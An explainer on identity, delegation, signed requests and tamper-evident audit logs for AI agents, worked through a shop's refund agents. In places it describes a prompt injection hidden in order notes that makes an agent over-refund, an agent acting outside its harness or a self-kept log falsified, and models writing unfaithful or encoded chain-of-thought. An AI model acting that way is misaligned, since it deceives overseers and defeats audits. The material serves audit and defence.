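*Re* (2026), a public comment that lists an autonomous agent called Astral as its primary author, argues that permissions are part of an agent's identity, so a model that can only read a social network is a fundamentally different entity from the same model with write access, tools and memory. This is a good reason not to use the model's name as the agent's identity, since P and R could run on the same model and have very different powers.

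The comment also proposes that agents keep their identity when they move to another provider. SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity systems, prefers in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) to tie an identity to specific hardware, software and an organisation, so that someone is accountable. SpruceID's argument is more persuasive for a shop's own agents, because the shop is responsible for P's refunds and has little reason to let P take its identity elsewhere.

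SpruceID proposes giving an agent a long-lived identity and short-lived permissions for each task. The shop could then follow P's record over several months without giving P permanent access to payments. The shop should also log the model, harness version, instance and task in separate fields, because P's identity stays the same when someone updates the model. If P's refunds started going wrong after an update, the version fields might be the only sign of the change.

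The model's name is usually weaker evidence than the harness's identity, because the shop can check which harness is running on its own machine, while the model often runs on a provider's computers. A certificate issued to P's harness doesn't prove which model generated the refund call.

Short-lived agents are harder to give identities to. *AIP* argues that issuing an X.509 certificate takes too long for agents that a program creates on demand. Suppose R starts 20 sub-agents to check 20 orders, and each finishes in two seconds. The shop could request a certificate for each one, which would slow the job down and fill the identity system with names nobody will use again. Or the sub-agents could share R's certificate, and each could add its own number to its log entries. The second option takes less work, but the numbers are only labels, and a faulty sub-agent could use the wrong one.

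A shared agent also makes it harder to withdraw authority. If P works for both R and a second agent, the shop may want to cut R's access without disrupting the other agent's refunds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can withdraw one link in a chain of delegation. P would keep its access as long as another independent link is valid. The log needs to record which link P used for each refund, or an investigator can't tell whether P still had authority for that refund.

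### Are the existing standards enough?

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. The refund token shows that P acts for a specific person and, if its scope is narrow enough, that P has permission for the action. It doesn't show that P is an AI agent.

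South and colleagues see no need for a completely new system. They compare delegating to an agent with letting a calendar app read a user's calendar, although an agent's greater autonomy calls for more care. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes such work as extending OAuth and OpenID Connect (a login standard based on OAuth) with agent-specific credentials.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, takes a similar position. It applies and extends existing standards instead of defining new protocols. The WIMSE group adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by September 2026.

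*AIP*, which proposes a new protocol, argues that this approach is inadequate. One of its objections is that if R holds a signed JWT for refunds up to 100 euros, it can't reduce the limit to 40 before passing the token to P, because any change invalidates the signature. R can use token exchange to ask the login server for a narrower token, but it then needs a connection to that server at every handover. Some newer credentials let R add the restriction itself and prevent P from removing it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a model may still choose the restriction, so the cryptography would protect the limit even if it were badly chosen.

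SpruceID also says that OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM don't fully cover chains of delegation, permissions that work across organisations, or checks without a network connection. SpruceID sells products that address these gaps, but Reece (2026) gives a similar account in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, explaining that the existing mechanisms were meant for a single trust domain and a small number of handovers.

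Those limits matter less to a shop whose agents all use one login server. SPIFFE and token exchange already put Alice, P and R in the payment server's log for the refund, so the shop would gain little from a new kind of identity. A company whose agents hire other companies' agents has more reason to adopt one.

Meanwhile, vendors are selling their own versions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) names Microsoft Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta among many others, and warns that these products have limited ability to work together. If R's identity comes from one product and P's from another, the shop may have to match two sets of names by hand.

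Decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on a single platform, are a common suggestion for agents that work across organisations. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that they don't by themselves establish an agent's legal authority or show that nobody has modified the agent since it received its credentials. A shop that adopted decentralised identifiers would still have to record Alice's authorisation and the version of P that issued the refund.

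## How can an outside service tell whose agent it is dealing with?

The refund token works because the payment company has agreed to trust the shop's login server. Most websites that an agent visits have no such agreement with its operator. Suppose the shop wants P to confirm that the customer has returned the goods before it refunds order 1042, so P looks up the parcel on a courier's website. The courier has no contract with the shop and knows nothing about P, so it has only the web request to tell it whose agent P is.

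### User-agent strings and network addresses

A web request usually carries a user-agent string, a short text that names the software sending it. P's might be "shop-agent-P/1.0", but any program can send the same text. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that websites also use the string to decide how to display a page, so an agent that controls a Chromium browser may need to send Chromium's string for pages to work properly.

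A network address is harder to fake because the website sends its reply there, but it may not reveal who is using it. If P runs on a rented cloud server, the address belongs to the cloud company, which may assign it to another customer next week. The shop could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major say this is expensive and slow, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. If Alice runs an agent on her laptop, the courier sees the same address as when she browses the site herself.

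A secret shared between the shop and the courier would be better evidence, but the shop would have to arrange one with every website P might visit and replace each one regularly.

### Signed web requests

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group aims to replace these methods with digital signatures. *WG Action* (2025) announced the group in October 2025, with a scope that covers search crawlers, web archivers and AI agents that use websites on people's behalf. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google are drafting the group's protocol, which builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a standard for signing selected parts of a web request. The IETF had planned to send the specification for final review in April 2026, but it was still a working draft that September.

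To use the protocol, the shop creates a pair of keys. P's harness keeps the private key, and the shop publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own domain:

```text
https://agents.shop.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

P's request to the courier might then look like this, with line breaks added:

```text
GET /returns/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: courier.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.shop.example"
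Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                       "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1791191610; expires=1791191670;
                 keyid="(fingerprint of P's public key)";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature itself):
```

`Signature-Agent` tells the courier where to find the key, and `Signature-Input` lists what P signed. The protocol leaves much of that choice to the agent:

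| Part of the request | Must the agent sign it? | Effect of signing it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the website, or the full address of the page | One of the two | The signature fails on other websites, or on other pages |
| `Signature-Agent` | Yes | Nobody can substitute another operator's URL |
| Creation time, expiry time, key fingerprint, tag | Yes | The signature works for a limited time and with one key |
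| Method and path | No | The signature works for one type of request to one page |
| Body, such as a completed form | No | Nobody can alter the content without breaking the signature |

If P signed only the required parts and named just the website, anyone who obtained a copy of the request could reuse the signature on any of the courier's pages until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, but that still gives an attacker a long time to reuse one. The signature in the example above is valid for only one minute and one page.

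Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, told the IETF's HTTP group that he and a colleague worried that these signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so a copy wouldn't work on another connection. The September draft doesn't require this.

### What the receiver checks

When P's request arrives, the courier's server would go through these steps:

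1. It reads the three signature headers. It can ignore any signature without the `web-bot-auth` tag.
2. It looks for a stored key that matches both the shop's URL and the fingerprint. If it has none, it fetches the shop's list of keys over an encrypted connection, without following redirects.
3. It reconstructs the signed text from the request it received, checks the signature with the key, and confirms that the signature hasn't expired.
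4. It logs the URL and decides under its own rules whether to answer.

In step 2, the server should match the URL as well as the fingerprint. Otherwise, an attacker could visit the courier with a key published on the attacker's own domain, then sign a new request with that key but give the shop's URL. A server that looks up keys by fingerprint alone would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and record the visit as the shop's. The shop couldn't detect this, because the server would never fetch the shop's list.

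The check can also be inconclusive, for example if the shop's list of keys is offline. Meunier and Major advise that servers record such a request as "unverified", separately from valid and invalid ones. Otherwise an outage at the shop could make P look like an impostor.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the shop's URL signed those parts of the request. It doesn't prove that the shop is honest, that P is working correctly or that anyone authorised the visit. It doesn't identify Alice either, since the IETF excluded end-user authentication from the group's work. It also doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a simple script that uses the same key.

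An agent may also reach a website through a remote browser run by another company. The agent and the browser can both sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. This shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but Meunier and Major caution that it doesn't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

If a thief copies P's private key, the shop can remove the matching public key from its list, but it can't alert the websites that have stored a copy of the list. Copies of the draft's sample list stay valid for a day, so the thief could keep visiting some websites as P for up to a day after the shop discovered the theft.

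Signatures are still much better evidence than user-agent strings. The protocol forbids signatures made with a shared secret, because either side could have produced them. With a key pair, the courier can check P's signature but can't forge it. To use the signature as evidence later, the courier has to keep the signed headers and a copy of the public key, because the shop will eventually remove the key from its list. If the log only recorded "verified", an investigator would have to trust the courier. If P had submitted a form without signing the body, the signature wouldn't show what P had entered.

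### Agent cards and registries

The IETF limited Web Bot Auth to websites that mainly serve people, which leaves out traffic between agents. If the courier has its own agent, P might contact it through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025. An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, provider, skills, web address and accepted login methods. The publisher can sign the card, so P could detect whether an attacker had replaced the courier's address.

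A signed card helps P recognise the courier's agent more than it helps the courier recognise P, because the card describes the agent that receives requests. P still has to authenticate with one of the login methods listed on the card, such as OAuth. The signature also doesn't show that the description is true, since a dishonest operator can sign a card that lists skills its agent doesn't have.

The courier can learn little about an unfamiliar shop from its web address alone. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, proposes a similar card for agents that visit websites, listing each agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. If P's card gave an expected rate of ten requests a minute and P sent a thousand, the courier would have good reason to block it and suspect a fault or a stolen key. The draft's June version takes most of its field names from an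 existing OAuth list, so developers don't have to learn a new vocabulary.

A registry is a list of such agents, which the courier could use instead of investigating each new URL itself. If the registry contains only URLs, the courier still fetches the keys from the shop, so whoever runs the registry can't substitute a false key. If it contains copies of the keys, Meunier and Major require a current proof signed with those keys before a website may attribute a request to the shop's URL. Neither kind of registry shows that an agent is trustworthy unless the registry's operator investigates the entries. The IETF group won't do this, because its charter excludes tracking or assigning reputation.

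### Credentials from third parties

The courier may want confirmation from someone other than the shop. A verifiable credential is a signed statement by an issuer about a person, organisation or program, which the holder can show to anyone. A business register could issue one stating that the shop is a registered company, and the shop could issue another stating that P may look up its returns. The courier could check both signatures without contacting either issuer during the visit, but it might still need to check whether an issuer had withdrawn a credential.

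SpruceID proposes storing an agent's permissions as credentials in a digital wallet, where other organisations can inspect them. It also wants every agent's identifier to be traceable to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that a court can hold responsible. This would help after an incident, but it works only if the outside service trusts the issuer. SpruceID recommended that NIST build a demonstration comparing the approach with OAuth on security, scale and overhead. That is reasonable, because the case for credentials still rests largely on their design.

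Credentials often refer to their subjects by decentralised identifiers (DIDs). A DID leads to a document containing public keys, and its owner can replace the keys without changing the identifier. How independent a DID is depends on its method. The `did:web` method uses an ordinary domain name, so the shop would lose control of P's identifier if it lost its domain.

AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, uses DIDs for all its accounts. More than 40 autonomous agents operate there, according to astral100 (2026), the account behind the public comment that lists an AI agent as its main author. Some developers have drafted a scheme in which an agent publishes a record naming its operator and the operator publishes a matching record. Readers trust the claim only if both records exist. A stranger's agent therefore couldn't pass itself off as the shop's, although a fraudster who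 controlled both accounts could still invent an operator. Either party can end the link by deleting its record, so an investigator would need a copy from the time of the incident.

Enterprise standards cover external agents from untrusted sources least. NIST's concept paper on agent identity leaves them out of its initial effort, an omission astral100 objects to.

### Evidence of consent in a payment

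A supplier that accepts payment from an agent needs to know who runs the agent and whether the buyer agreed to the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records the buyer's agreement in signed documents called mandates. Suppose Alice asks R to buy packing boxes from a new supplier for no more than 60 euros. The first published version of AP2 provided two ways to handle this purchase.

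If Alice is present, R fills a basket and the supplier signs an offer listing the items and price. Alice sees the offer on her own device and approves it with a key stored there, which creates a Cart Mandate. If she later denies the purchase, the supplier can produce her signature on that exact basket, and if the supplier charges 80 euros for a 55-euro basket, she can produce the supplier's signature on the 55-euro offer.

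If Alice won't be present, she signs in advance an Intent Mandate that sets out what R may buy and under what conditions. R writes a description of her request in plain language, and she confirms it. A separate Payment Mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

An Intent Mandate is weaker evidence than a Cart Mandate because Alice hasn't seen the final basket. If R buys 50-euro boxes that are too small for the shop's goods, the mandate shows that the price was within her limit, but whether she consented to those boxes depends on how precisely R described them. A Cart Mandate avoids that problem, but it can't show that Alice read the basket before she approved it.

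### What an identifier could link to

*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier for each instance. This could show which of the shop's agents made a mistake, which a URL shared by all of them doesn't. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance and incident history.

The proposed ID is a container with two parts. The first is an identifier that combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. The second is a set of attributes, or links to them. The paper tentatively suggests three for a start:

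- A system card, which documents how the system works and how it performed in tests.
- A database of incidents involving the system.
- The IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

The third would connect R and P if R had created P for the task. In the paper's example, a user directs an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several different companies. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. Investigators then follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that they might also trace the calls back through network addresses, though more slowly.

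The deployer, the company that runs the system for users, would issue the IDs. It can easily assign a new one when a user opens a new chat. It would also assign a new one when a user regenerates a reply and continues from there, because the two conversations may diverge. But it can't detect every new agent, because a user could combine two instances of the system in a program on their own computer, or copy the text of one session into another to break the link between them.

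An outside service would have to guard against three kinds of fraud: someone changes an ID on its way to the service, invents an ID in the deployer's name, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and signatures can deal with the first two, but guarding against the third requires binding the ID to the agent's output. Web Bot Auth could provide some of this protection, because it lets an agent sign additional headers. If P put an instance ID in one of them, the courier would know that the ID came from someone with the shop's key. The courier would still have to trust the shop to number its instances correctly.

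The paper considers IDs most justified for actions with large effects, such as big payments or phone calls to people. It doesn't propose requiring them everywhere, and it recommends limited experiments in which services slow down agents without IDs but still admit them.

### Do deployed agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. It included general-purpose products that were widely used or came from major developers, and excluded agents for a single field, such as coding.

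| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on how they access websites, including whether they obey site owners' rules for bots | 16 |
| Publish a stable user-agent string and network addresses | 7 |
| Use a user-agent string like Chrome's and home or local network addresses | 6 |
| Support A2A | 6 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 |

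The one agent that signed its requests was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which used HTTP Message Signatures. All six that supported A2A were business platforms.

These figures describe what developers had documented. Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved, so some agents may identify themselves in ways their developers hadn't made public. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some of the business platforms also reach the web through other companies' search or scraping services, which makes their own behavior harder to determine. The data predates most of the work on Web Bot Auth, so the number of agents that sign their requests may have risen since. Even so, a courier that accepted only signed agents at the end of 2025 would have turned away almost every major product.

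Some developers have a reason not to identify their agents, since websites may block agents that are identified. Browser Use advertised that its agent could bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, and so doesn't have to follow rules written for crawlers. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent.

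### Dishonest operators can decline to sign

Meunier and Major accept that a fraudster can send unsigned requests, or sign them under a new domain and abandon it after the first complaint. Their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, and its main benefit is stopping others from impersonating those operators. That alone would help the shop, which could show that a flood of requests sent in P's name didn't carry P's signature.

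*IDs for AI Systems* goes further and suggests that services limit what clients without IDs can do. But people's browsers don't sign requests either, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is a bot or has something to hide. A courier that slowed down every unsigned request would therefore slow down most of its human customers. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests CAPTCHA puzzles as a temporary way to tell people from bots, but acknowledges that software is getting better at solving them. The IETF group has left the problem of telling people from bots out of its work.

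ID requirements are more practical where human customers already face checks. A bank that verifies its customers' identities can also demand an agent's ID before a large transfer. A fraudster might still borrow an honest operator's ID, or have someone with an ID buy the goods and pass them on. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor and offers no firm solution. It also advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive, since a stolen one could lead to accusations against an innocent user.

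### Large firms could become gatekeepers

If websites accept only agents they recognise, a few large companies could end up deciding which agents can use the web. Websites often use a proxy, a server run by a company such as Cloudflare, to filter traffic before it reaches them, and the protocol lets the proxy check signatures for them. A proxy company that rejected P's signature could shut P out of thousands of websites at once. *IDs for AI Systems* also foresees a separate channel for agents with IDs, with severe disadvantages for everyone else. People who run agents on their own computers would be especially at risk, because they have no deployer to issue an ID.

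The protocol lets anyone with a domain publish a key without registering or asking permission. Publishing a key costs a small shop far less than a block of network addresses. The IETF has told the group to avoid architectural bottlenecks and to address effects on the web's openness. For people without a deployer, *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

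These measures make it easy to obtain an identity, but they don't oblige anyone to accept it. The courier may have years of records on ChatGPT Agent and none on P. If the courier admits only agents with a good record, P can never build one. The suggestion to slow down unknown agents instead of blocking them addresses this problem better than any feature of the signature, but each website or proxy company would have to adopt it voluntarily.

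### A stable identifier can track the user

An agent that presents the same identifier everywhere can be tracked across services, much as a browser can be tracked with cookies. If Alice's assistant kept one ID for a year, the businesses it dealt with could combine their records and learn what she buys, where she travels and when she is ill. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that advertisers or political campaigns could single out an agent and try to influence its recommendations to its user.

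Meunier and Major recommend that a key represent a company or a role instead of a person, and that operators avoid long-lived key identifiers where they can. Replacing the keys does little to prevent tracking, because the URL stays the same and the protocol uses it to let websites recognise an agent after its keys change. Sharing a URL with many others does protect users. The courier can't single out one user of ChatGPT Agent by the agent's signature, but it can single out a freelancer who runs one agent on a personal domain.

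The freelancer could use a different domain for each service. The courier would recognise the agent from one visit to the next but couldn't match it to the supplier's records by URL. The freelancer would have to pay for several domains and build a reputation separately with each service.

Better attribution generally means less privacy, because an ID that lets an investigator identify Alice can also let an advertiser identify her. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes selective disclosure, in which different parties see different attributes, and would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings. For a parcel lookup, the courier would learn only that the request came from the shop. For a large payment, the authorities could also learn that Alice was the user, though no technical measure would stop them from sharing her name.

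## How can anyone check that a log is complete and unaltered?

A signed web request shows that the sender had P's key, but the shop's own record of the refund usually has no such protection. It is a file on the shop's computers, and anyone with the right permissions can edit it. If the customer receives 400 euros instead of 40 and the shop blames the payment company, the payment company has good reason to doubt the shop's log. It might doubt any of four properties:

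| Property | Question | How it could fail in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the log since the harness wrote it? | Someone changes 400 to 40 in P's tool call |
| Completeness | Does the log contain every action? | P issues a second refund by a route the harness doesn't record |
| Truth | Does each entry match what happened? | The harness records a refund that the payment server refused |
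| Attribution | Which agent, operator and person are behind the entry? | A copied configuration puts P's refund under R's ID |

Cryptography can protect a log's integrity very well and helps with attribution. It does little to ensure that the log is complete or true, which usually requires a second record of the same events.

### Hash chains

A hash function, H, turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. The code is 32 bytes long for SHA-256, a common choice. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code. In a hash chain, each hash covers one record and the hash before it:

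```text
h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)
```

Here r_i is record number i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose R asked for 40 euros and P wrongly requested 400. The log might contain these three records, with invented hashes:

```text
r_1: R asks P to refund 40 euros for order 1042
r_2: P calls issue_refund for order 1042, 400 euros
r_3: payment server replies "refund accepted"
```

h_1 = H(h_0, r_1) = b7e2...
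h_2 = H(h_1, r_2) = 1c94...
h_3 = H(h_2, r_3) = e05a...
```

Someone at the shop then changes 400 to 40 in r_2, so that the payment company appears to have made the mistake. The altered record no longer produces 1c94. The culprit can calculate a new h_2, but then h_3 no longer matches, so the culprit has to recalculate every later hash. The chain is then consistent again, and the only sign of the change is that it no longer ends in e05a. The payment company can detect the change if it kept a copy of the original h_3.

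The method works only if every program writes a record in exactly the same way. Two programs may put the fields of a JSON record in a different order, which changes the hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by using a binary format with a fixed order.

### Merkle trees

To check r_2 against the end of a long chain, the payment company would need every later record too, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four records:

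```text
root = H( H(H(r_1), H(r_2)), H(H(r_3), H(r_4)) )
```

To prove that r_2 belongs to the log, the shop sends the payment company r_2, the hash of r_1 and the combined hash of r_3 and r_4. The company calculates the root from these and compares it with the root it already has. It learns nothing useful about r_4, which could be another customer's refund.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of about a million (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. According to *Right to History* (2026), the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 KB. Another short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order.

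The tree can also contain hashes of the records while the records are kept in separate, encrypted storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so a shop could let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But if the shop loses the stored records, the root proves only that they once existed.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

If the shop signs the root with its private key, it can't easily deny later that it produced the log. But it can also sign a rewritten log. It could keep two logs with the same beginning and show one to the payment company and the other to an auditor. Both would pass every internal check. Someone outside the shop has to hold a root from before the change to expose such a fork.

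These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the record of a whole agent run, credits Haber and Stornetta with using hash chains to time-stamp documents. It also cites Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of websites' security certificates. Its system combines a signature, a Merkle log and a trusted timestamp, in which an outside authority confirms that a hash existed at a certain time.

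The right witness depends on whom the parties already trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping authority or a transparency log, which is an append-only log that outsiders can check. A public blockchain is useful when the parties haven't agreed on anyone. Since the shop and the payment company already have a contract, they could name a witness in it.

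Bindschaedler and colleagues also measured the overhead of each layer of protection on simulated agent logs of 10,000 events. They tested detection by tampering with the log at ten positions.

| Logging method | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
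| With a hash chain added | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With each root sent to a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect a change to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The results in *Agent Flight Recorder* show that the full system takes a total of 48 microseconds per event, although the abstract describes this as added time. Compared with plain logging, the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. For a million events, that is about 27 seconds of computing and 240 MB of storage, which is negligible next to the model calls. The 30-millisecond delays occur when the system closes a batch and signs its root, and a real system could do part of this in the background.

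The full system added about 14 microseconds per event in five real runs of a coding agent, which had only 38 events in total. At the prices the paper assumes, the blockchain fees for 100,000 events would be about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger batches cost less but leave recent events without a witness for longer. At one event per second, a batch of 100 gives an intruder up to 100 seconds to rewrite the newest entries. The paper didn't test timestamping authorities or transparency logs, so it doesn't show whether a blockchain is worth the extra cost.

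### SCITT

The IETF has standardised a general kind of transparency log under the name Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define how it works. If the shop used it for its agent logs, the process would be:

1. Every hour, the shop signs a statement containing the root of that hour's log. The log itself stays with the shop.
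2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which it has to make available to everyone who relies on it.
3. The service adds the statement to its append-only log and returns a signed receipt.
4. The payment company uses the service's public key to check the receipt, without having to contact the service.

If the shop later registered a different root for the same hour, anyone with access to the service's log could see both roots. If the service showed different logs to different people, its signed receipts would contradict each other and could be used as evidence against it.

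SCITT became an IETF standards-track document, RFC 9943, in June 2026. Its examples come from software supply chains, such as a car manufacturer that wants to know which components its software contains. The same structure can hold statements about agents, but the standard lets the issuer choose the format of a statement's content, so two companies would still have to agree on how to describe an agent run. The supporting documents are less advanced. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the programming interface as still being edited and a profile for receipts as due for consideration on 17 December 2026.

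### A sealed log can still be false or incomplete

If P's harness records a refund of 40 euros when P requested 400, a hash chain will preserve the wrong figure. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registering a statement proves only who issued it, and that issuers can choose which statements to register. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it.

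*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

Zhao also gives a logical argument that no method of reading a single log can show that the log is complete. Suppose the shop claims that a person approved every refund P issued in October, and its log contains 50 refunds, each with an approval. Those may have been the only refunds, or the harness may have left out a fifty-first that P issued without approval. The log would be identical in both cases, with valid hashes and signatures, so an auditor who has only this log can't confirm the claim.

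Disproving the claim that every refund was approved is easier than proving it, because one refund without an approval is enough. But the auditor needs a complete record of approvals from a source outside the shop's control. If part of that record is missing, the auditor can't conclude that nobody approved the refund. In such cases, Zhao recommends giving the verdict "undecidable" and naming the missing record, so that the operator knows what to keep next time.

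### Comparing two records

The remedy is to have someone else record the same actions. The payment server already does this for refunds. For other actions, the shop could send P's requests through a gateway that P can't alter or bypass. The gateway needs separate administrators, because a second log adds little if the same person can edit both.

Evaluators can do the same in tests. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses only evidence from channels that the agents can't manipulate, including snapshots of the environment before and after each run. In the refund test, a snapshot of order 1042 would show the amount paid even if the harness had recorded nothing.

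Numbering the entries makes deletions easier to detect. If the harness's log jumps from entry 17 to entry 19, someone has probably removed entry 18. But if the harness never recorded an action, the action has no number and leaves no gap. Including the number in each request to the payment server helps, because the server can then report a missing number and refuse requests without one. This makes it harder for P to act outside the harness.

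An auditor should compare the two logs in both directions, since either may contain entries that the other lacks:

| Harness's log | Payment server's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 40 euros | The logs agree, which is strong evidence if different people control them |
| 40 euros | 400 euros | The request changed on the way, the server misread it, or one log is wrong |
| 40 euros | No entry | The request never arrived, the server lost its record, or the harness recorded an action that didn't happen |
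| No entry | 40 euros | P acted outside the harness, the harness lost the entry, or someone else used P's credential |

The auditor can make this comparison only if both logs contain the amount. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log, from fidelity, whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. OpenTelemetry's default trace of the refund has coverage but little fidelity, since it omits the amount. Zhao finds a similar weakness in the WIMSE group's September 2026 draft on agent identity. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields don't include the arguments that determine an action's effect.

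Even if two logs match, both may be missing an action, such as a refund made through a different payment company. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they haven't yet built this. With such hardware, an auditor could check that nobody had disabled the recording, although P might still find a route around the gateway.

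### Tracing an action back to its source

Even with a complete and unaltered log, an investigator may not be able to tell why P refunded 400 euros. Suppose the customer hid the refund instruction in the notes on order 1042. The log might contain both the notes and the refund, with hundreds of entries between them, and the investigator would have to work out that they were connected.

A provenance graph records such connections explicitly. W3C PROV, a web standard, builds these graphs from entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents. An agent in PROV is anyone or anything responsible for an activity, so Alice, the customer and P would all be agents. Named relations join them together. The investigator could follow the refund back like this:

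```text
refund of 400 euros    wasGeneratedBy    run of issue_refund
run of issue_refund    wasInformedBy     call to P's model
call to P's model      used              P's prompt
P's prompt             wasDerivedFrom    notes on order 1042
notes on order 1042    wasAttributedTo   customer
```

The investigator could also search forwards from the notes to find any other refunds they influenced.

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. Its software records a tool's inputs and outputs after the developer adds one line above the tool's code, and a wrapper around the model records each prompt and response.

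Souza and colleagues demonstrated the graph on a simulated version of a metal 3D printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model scored the possible settings and an agent using GPT-4o chose one. Each choice affected the next, so one mistake could spread through the part. Researchers could use the graph to trace a faulty choice back to its prompt and sensor data, then forward to the layers it affected. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It shows that this kind of tracing is possible, but they didn't measure how often the results were right or how much time the graph saved.

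A graph of this kind shows which documents the model was given, but not which one changed its decision. If P's prompt contained the order notes, the returns policy and three emails, the graph would connect the refund to all five. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that PROV cannot directly record that evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because this depends on what the documents mean. To test whether the notes caused the refund, the investigator could rerun the model call several times with the notes and several times without them, using a simulated payment server. If P requested 400 euros only when it could read the notes, the notes would be the likely cause.

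### Reasoning text as a record of intent

Booth and colleagues at NIST ask how organisations can ensure that agents log their "actions and intent" in a verifiable way. A payment server can confirm P's actions, but nobody outside the model can confirm its intent. The nearest thing to a record of intent is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they act.

Opinions differ on whether to log an agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the proposed tool call as the agent's intent and leave out the reasoning, because reasoning text varies between models and versions, may contain private information, and may be covered by a provider's ban on logging it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information. If the shop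 logged only the tool call, the log would show that P proposed to refund 400 euros but not why.

Reasoning text is useful evidence of intent only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that led to the action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways it can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. Evaluators can look for this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the hint changes the answer. A model may also need the extra computation that writing the text allows, while the words describe something else, so evaluators alter parts of the text to see whether the model's performance falls as expected. Or a model may hide information in its choice of words. If rewording the text without changing its meaning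 makes the model perform worse, the model was probably relying on the exact wording.

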